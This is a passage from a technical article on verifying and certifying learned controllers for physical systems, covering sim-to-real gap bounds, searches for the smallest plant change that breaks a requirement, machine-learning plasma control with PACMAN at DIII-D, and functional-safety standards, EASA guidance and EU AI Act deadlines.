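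In a second example, a rover drives in the dark. Its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction, and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second, until it switches on its headlights and the errors return to zero. Lin and colleagues first simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state on a grid. The results stabilised after 1,000 runs but missed many states from which the worst errors lead to a collision. Stable results therefore don't show that a test has found the dangerous cases. Worst-case analysis also showed how long the rover could safely drive before it had to turn on its headlights. A network that imitated the rover's predictive controller had to turn them on slightly earlier than the original controller did.

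### Measuring the gap

A bound on sensing errors doesn't cover errors in the model of the plant's motion. Engineers can measure these modeling errors by running the model and the real system from the same states with the same commands and comparing their next states. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses a finite number of such comparisons to derive a bound γ(x, u) for every state x and command u. With a stated probability, the two systems' next states, averaged over the noise, differ by at most γ(x, u) in each variable. An earlier paper, *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025), uses a neural network to represent the gap.

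The bound on the gap between the model and the plant can vary from state to state, which is useful because a car model may be accurate on a straight road and poor in a skid. The bound depends on a Lipschitz constant for the gap, and if that constant is too small, the bound may be wrong where nobody took measurements. The probabilities of error also add up. With six state variables and a 1 percent chance of error in each bound, the guaranteed probability that all six bounds hold is only 94 percent.

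An engineer can add the measured gap to the disturbances in a proof. In the one-dimensional example from the earlier sections, the closed loop was x⁺ = 0.5x + w, and the set |x| ≤ 1 was safe for disturbances w up to 0.5. A gap of 0.4 is acceptable by itself. If noise adds another 0.15, the total is 0.55 and the proof fails, even though the bound on the average gap is still correct.

### Training on many simulators

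Domain randomisation reduces the effect of the gap between the simulator and the physical plant by training the controller on many versions of the simulator, each with different values for quantities such as mass and friction. The controller then has to work across the whole range instead of exploiting one set of values.

This tolerance usually reduces performance somewhat. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = x + bu and the controller is u = −Kx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − bK. If b is exactly 0.5, the best choice is K = 2, which brings x to zero in one step, but that loop becomes unstable if b exceeds 1. If b could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, a K of about 1.54 minimises the worst-case error after a step. At most 54 percent of the error then remains for any b in that range, and the loop stays stable until b reaches 1.3. When b is 0.5, however, this controller leaves 23 percent of the error after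 one step, while K = 2 leaves none.

Randomised training still only optimises for high reward and does not cover parameter values outside the chosen range, so engineers need to find out how much change the finished controller can tolerate.

### Finding the smallest harmful change

Zhang and colleagues proposed a direct way to answer that question. They describe the plant with a list of parameters δ, where δ₀ holds the expected values. A controller tolerates δ if every run of the plant with those parameters satisfies the STL formula. Computing all the tolerable parameters is impractical, so they search for the smallest change that breaks the requirement:

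minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to: some run of the plant with parameters δ has negative robustness

Small changes matter most because they are the most likely. Engineers can use the result to retrain the controller or to build a monitor that warns when the plant drifts towards the harmful values.

The search has an upper layer that proposes a changed plant and a lower layer that runs an ordinary falsification search on it. The upper layer uses the lowest robustness found and the size of the change to choose the next plant. It tries up to 100 plants, and the lower layer runs up to 100 simulations on each, so a full search takes up to 10,000 simulations.

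Robustness alone can be a poor guide to how close a change is to causing a violation. In one example, a car must drive between two boundaries without going too fast, and the parameters scale its steering and speed commands. Two changed versions of the car were about equally far from the original (0.190 and 0.184) and had similar worst-case robustness (0.130 and 0.125). But the first version's worst run was less similar to the original car's worst run, with a cosine similarity of 0.900, compared with 0.995 for the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a heuristic that favours changes that make the worst run differ more from the original's, since these may be closer to causing a violation.

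The method was tested on six simulated systems, with three searches per system. The table lists the smallest harmful change that each method found. The one-layer search uses an existing falsification tool to vary the plant and the run together.

| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
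| Car on a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Cruise control | not supported | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

With two layers, the search found a smaller harmful change than with one wherever both gave a result, though the difference for the water tank is negligible. The heuristic improved the result on four systems and worsened it on the other two. With only three searches each, some of these differences may be due to chance.

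The numbers are upper limits on what the controllers tolerate, because a smaller harmful change may exist. On cruise control, the heuristic search stopped at 0.138, although the plain search had found a harmful change at 0.110. The limit of 100 simulations per plant is also low, because falsification tools often need several hundred to find a violation. The distances are scaled and each system has its own parameters, so the table does not show that the lander's controller is 15 times as fragile as the water tank's.

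The stress tests of Beirami and Islam's F-16 throttle controller used changes chosen in advance, so they don't identify the smallest change that causes a failure.

### Trials on real machines

Trials on the machine itself include every effect that the model leaves out. Two earlier successes showed that a network trained in simulation can control demanding hardware. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that such a network had controlled the plasma in a tokamak in Lausanne by setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In 2023, researchers in Zurich reported that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. They had recorded how the real drone's flight differed from the simulation, then added those differences to the simulator and trained the network further. Eight of Swift's ten defeats involved a collision, which is acceptable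 in racing but would not be in an aircraft carrying passengers.

#### PACMAN at DIII-D

More recent work at DIII-D concerns the software around the learned controllers. Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory developed a framework called PACMAN (Prediction and Control Using Machine Learning). According to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), most earlier machine learning tools for fusion were separate demonstrations, while PACMAN is meant to combine them in one system. It collects measurements, passes them to learned models, has controllers calculate commands from the models' outputs, and checks those commands before sending them.

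Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues describe five experiments on the tokamak. Only one used a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

| Goal | Role of the learned model | What sets the command | Time to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control plasma pressure and create barriers that keep heat in | Chooses the heating power | The reinforcement learning networks | 0.8 ms |
| Avoid tearing modes, a type of instability | Predicts their probability | Threshold rules that redirect microwave beams | 0.6 ms |
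| Predict bursts of energy at the plasma's edge | Predicts their probability | A separate algorithm outside PACMAN | 0.2 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Detects the waves | A proportional controller for beam power | 0.65 ms |
| Reach target profiles, such as density and rotation | Converts profiles into a simpler form | Model predictive control | 15 ms |

In the reinforcement learning experiment, one network assessed the heat barriers and selected one of three others, which set the power of the particle beams and microwaves. The team had trained them in a plasma simulator called RAPTOR. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues call this full machine learning control, because only the networks and fixed safety limits determined the heating. They illustrate it with recordings from a single plasma discharge, which show that the controller can work on the machine but not how often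 it would fail. They also mention four other experiments with PACMAN, two of which used reinforcement learning.

The other experiments give the learned model a narrower role. For tearing modes, the first microwave source changes its target when the predicted probability exceeds 10 percent, and the second when it exceeds 20 percent. An engineer can inspect and change these rules without retraining the network. Hale reports in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026) that the prediction in one experiment came about 200 milliseconds before the instability, whereas conventional controllers can react only after it has started.

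#### What protected the tokamak

PACMAN checks its inputs, for example by rejecting temperatures that aren't positive and measurements that are too old. If a controller lacks a valid input, it issues no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. PACMAN also keeps every command within fixed limits on gas valve voltages, heating power, mirror angles and coil currents. Lower-level software applies many of these limits again.

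These measures protect the equipment from extreme commands, but they don't predict where the plasma will go. Heating commands that are each within limits could together still lead to an instability. A fallback controller of the kind described in the previous section would have to check for this and bring the plasma to a safe state. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad command, and suggest adding an automatic procedure for shutting the plasma down. They also say PACMAN is too slow for some vertical movements of the plasma, which can end a discharge in less than a millisecond.

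Future fusion plants will need to be more fault-tolerant, because neutrons from the plasma are likely to damage sensors and actuators. In the May 2026 talk *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein (2026) presented machine learning methods designed to keep working when such hardware fails.

*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes tests for such problems that engineers can run in simulation first. The controller must keep the plasma's thermal energy and a measure of its magnetic field at chosen targets. On the simulated plant used for training, the average errors at the end of 100 runs were 1.6 and 1.9 percent. These small errors don't predict the outcome of two further tests. One adds a constant error to the energy measurement while the targets stay fixed, which shows how a faulty sensor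 changes the commands. The other replaces the model of how heat and particles move through the plasma, without retraining the controller.

### What approval asks for

A manufacturer needs more than a successful trial to get permission to sell a product. Regulators and customers also want evidence that dangerous failures are rare, that the developers followed a sound process, and that investigators can find out what caused an accident.

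#### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Its 2010 edition defines four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and the highest fewer than 10⁻⁸. Software doesn't wear out as hardware does, so the standard mainly prescribes methods for designing, reviewing and testing it. These methods suit code that people write and can inspect line by line, but are hard to apply to thousands of trained weights.

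Tests on the machine alone cannot establish such low failure rates. The rule from the section on simulation gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n hours without a dangerous failure. The lowest level would therefore require 300,000 such hours, or 34 years, and the highest about 34,000 years. Simulation can supply the hours, but the result then depends on the model's accuracy.

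ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how functional safety applies to AI. It covers AI used inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements. In 2025, its committee was drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements.

Adding a conventional safety function, as in the Simplex design, makes testing more manageable. Suppose the learned controller needs to be overridden once in 1,000 hours, and the override fails once in 10,000 attempts. Dangerous failures then occur about once in 10 million hours. Testing that rate directly would take about 30 million hours. Testing the two parts separately would take about 3,000 hours for the controller and 30,000 successful overrides, many of which engineers could stage on a test bench. The calculation assumes that the two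 failures are independent, which isn't true if both parts rely on the same sensor.

#### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the trained model works throughout them, and manage the remaining risk. These conditions play the same role as the starting states and disturbances in a proof. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but not yet reinforcement learning. A network trained to imitate an existing autopilot therefore fits its scope better than one that learned from rewards, even if the two have the same structure and a verification tool analyzes them in the same way. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal rules on trustworthy AI that build on the guidance.

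#### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The duties for such systems include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act was due to apply generally from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

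The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

The 2026 regulation also changed which law applies to machines such as factory robots and forklifts. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that it moved the EU's machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, so machinery law will cover AI in machines. The 2024 Act had already placed cars and aircraft in Section B and medical devices in Section A. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, concludes that the Act's technical duties no longer apply directly to machinery, and that a manufacturer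 should in principle not need a second conformity assessment for an AI safety component.

The replacement rules for machines don't exist yet, and Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, write that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery regulation. They worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. Without a record of what happened, nobody can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

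Manufacturers also lack most of the technical standards that would specify what evidence is sufficient. A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament timeline, by October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

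### Which duties the methods can meet

The table matches common demands of these standards and laws with the methods of the earlier sections.

| Demand | Tests | Proofs | Monitors and fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in all stated operating conditions | Sample the conditions | Cover all of them, for a given model | Detect when the plant leaves them |
| Dangerous failures are rare | Estimate the rate, if it isn't too low | Rule out failures within the model | Stop some failures from causing harm |
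| Robust to errors and faults | Introduce faults deliberately | Cover errors up to a stated size | Switch to a trusted controller |
| Automatic records | No | No | Log states, commands and warnings |
| Human oversight | Measure whether people react in time | No | Warn people and let them intervene |
| Data governance and documentation | Supply some of the evidence | Supply some of the evidence | Supply operating data |

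Proofs are best at meeting the first demand, but the stated conditions may be far wider than the sets current tools can handle. A manufacturer can narrow the permitted conditions until a proof succeeds, then use a monitor to keep the machine within them.

A fallback helps most directly with robustness, since the AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. A monitor's log could also have helped the forklift driver if it recorded the sensor readings as well as the brake command. Human oversight is more difficult for fast plants. Rothstein told Hale that a focused operator needs on the order of seconds to respond. PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds, so people can't approve each command, though they can choose the plasma's targets and stop an experiment.

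None of the methods can replace documentation of how the controller was developed. In reinforcement learning, most of the training data comes from a simulator, so the documentation has to describe the simulator, the reward and the range of training conditions.

Frequent retraining also complicates safety approval. Rothstein told Hale that a team using PACMAN could install a model in a week and replace it with a retrained one the week after. That pace suits a research machine with expert operators. A manufacturer that updated an approved product every week would have to repeat the tests and proofs each time, or rely on an override whose safety case doesn't depend on the network's weights.
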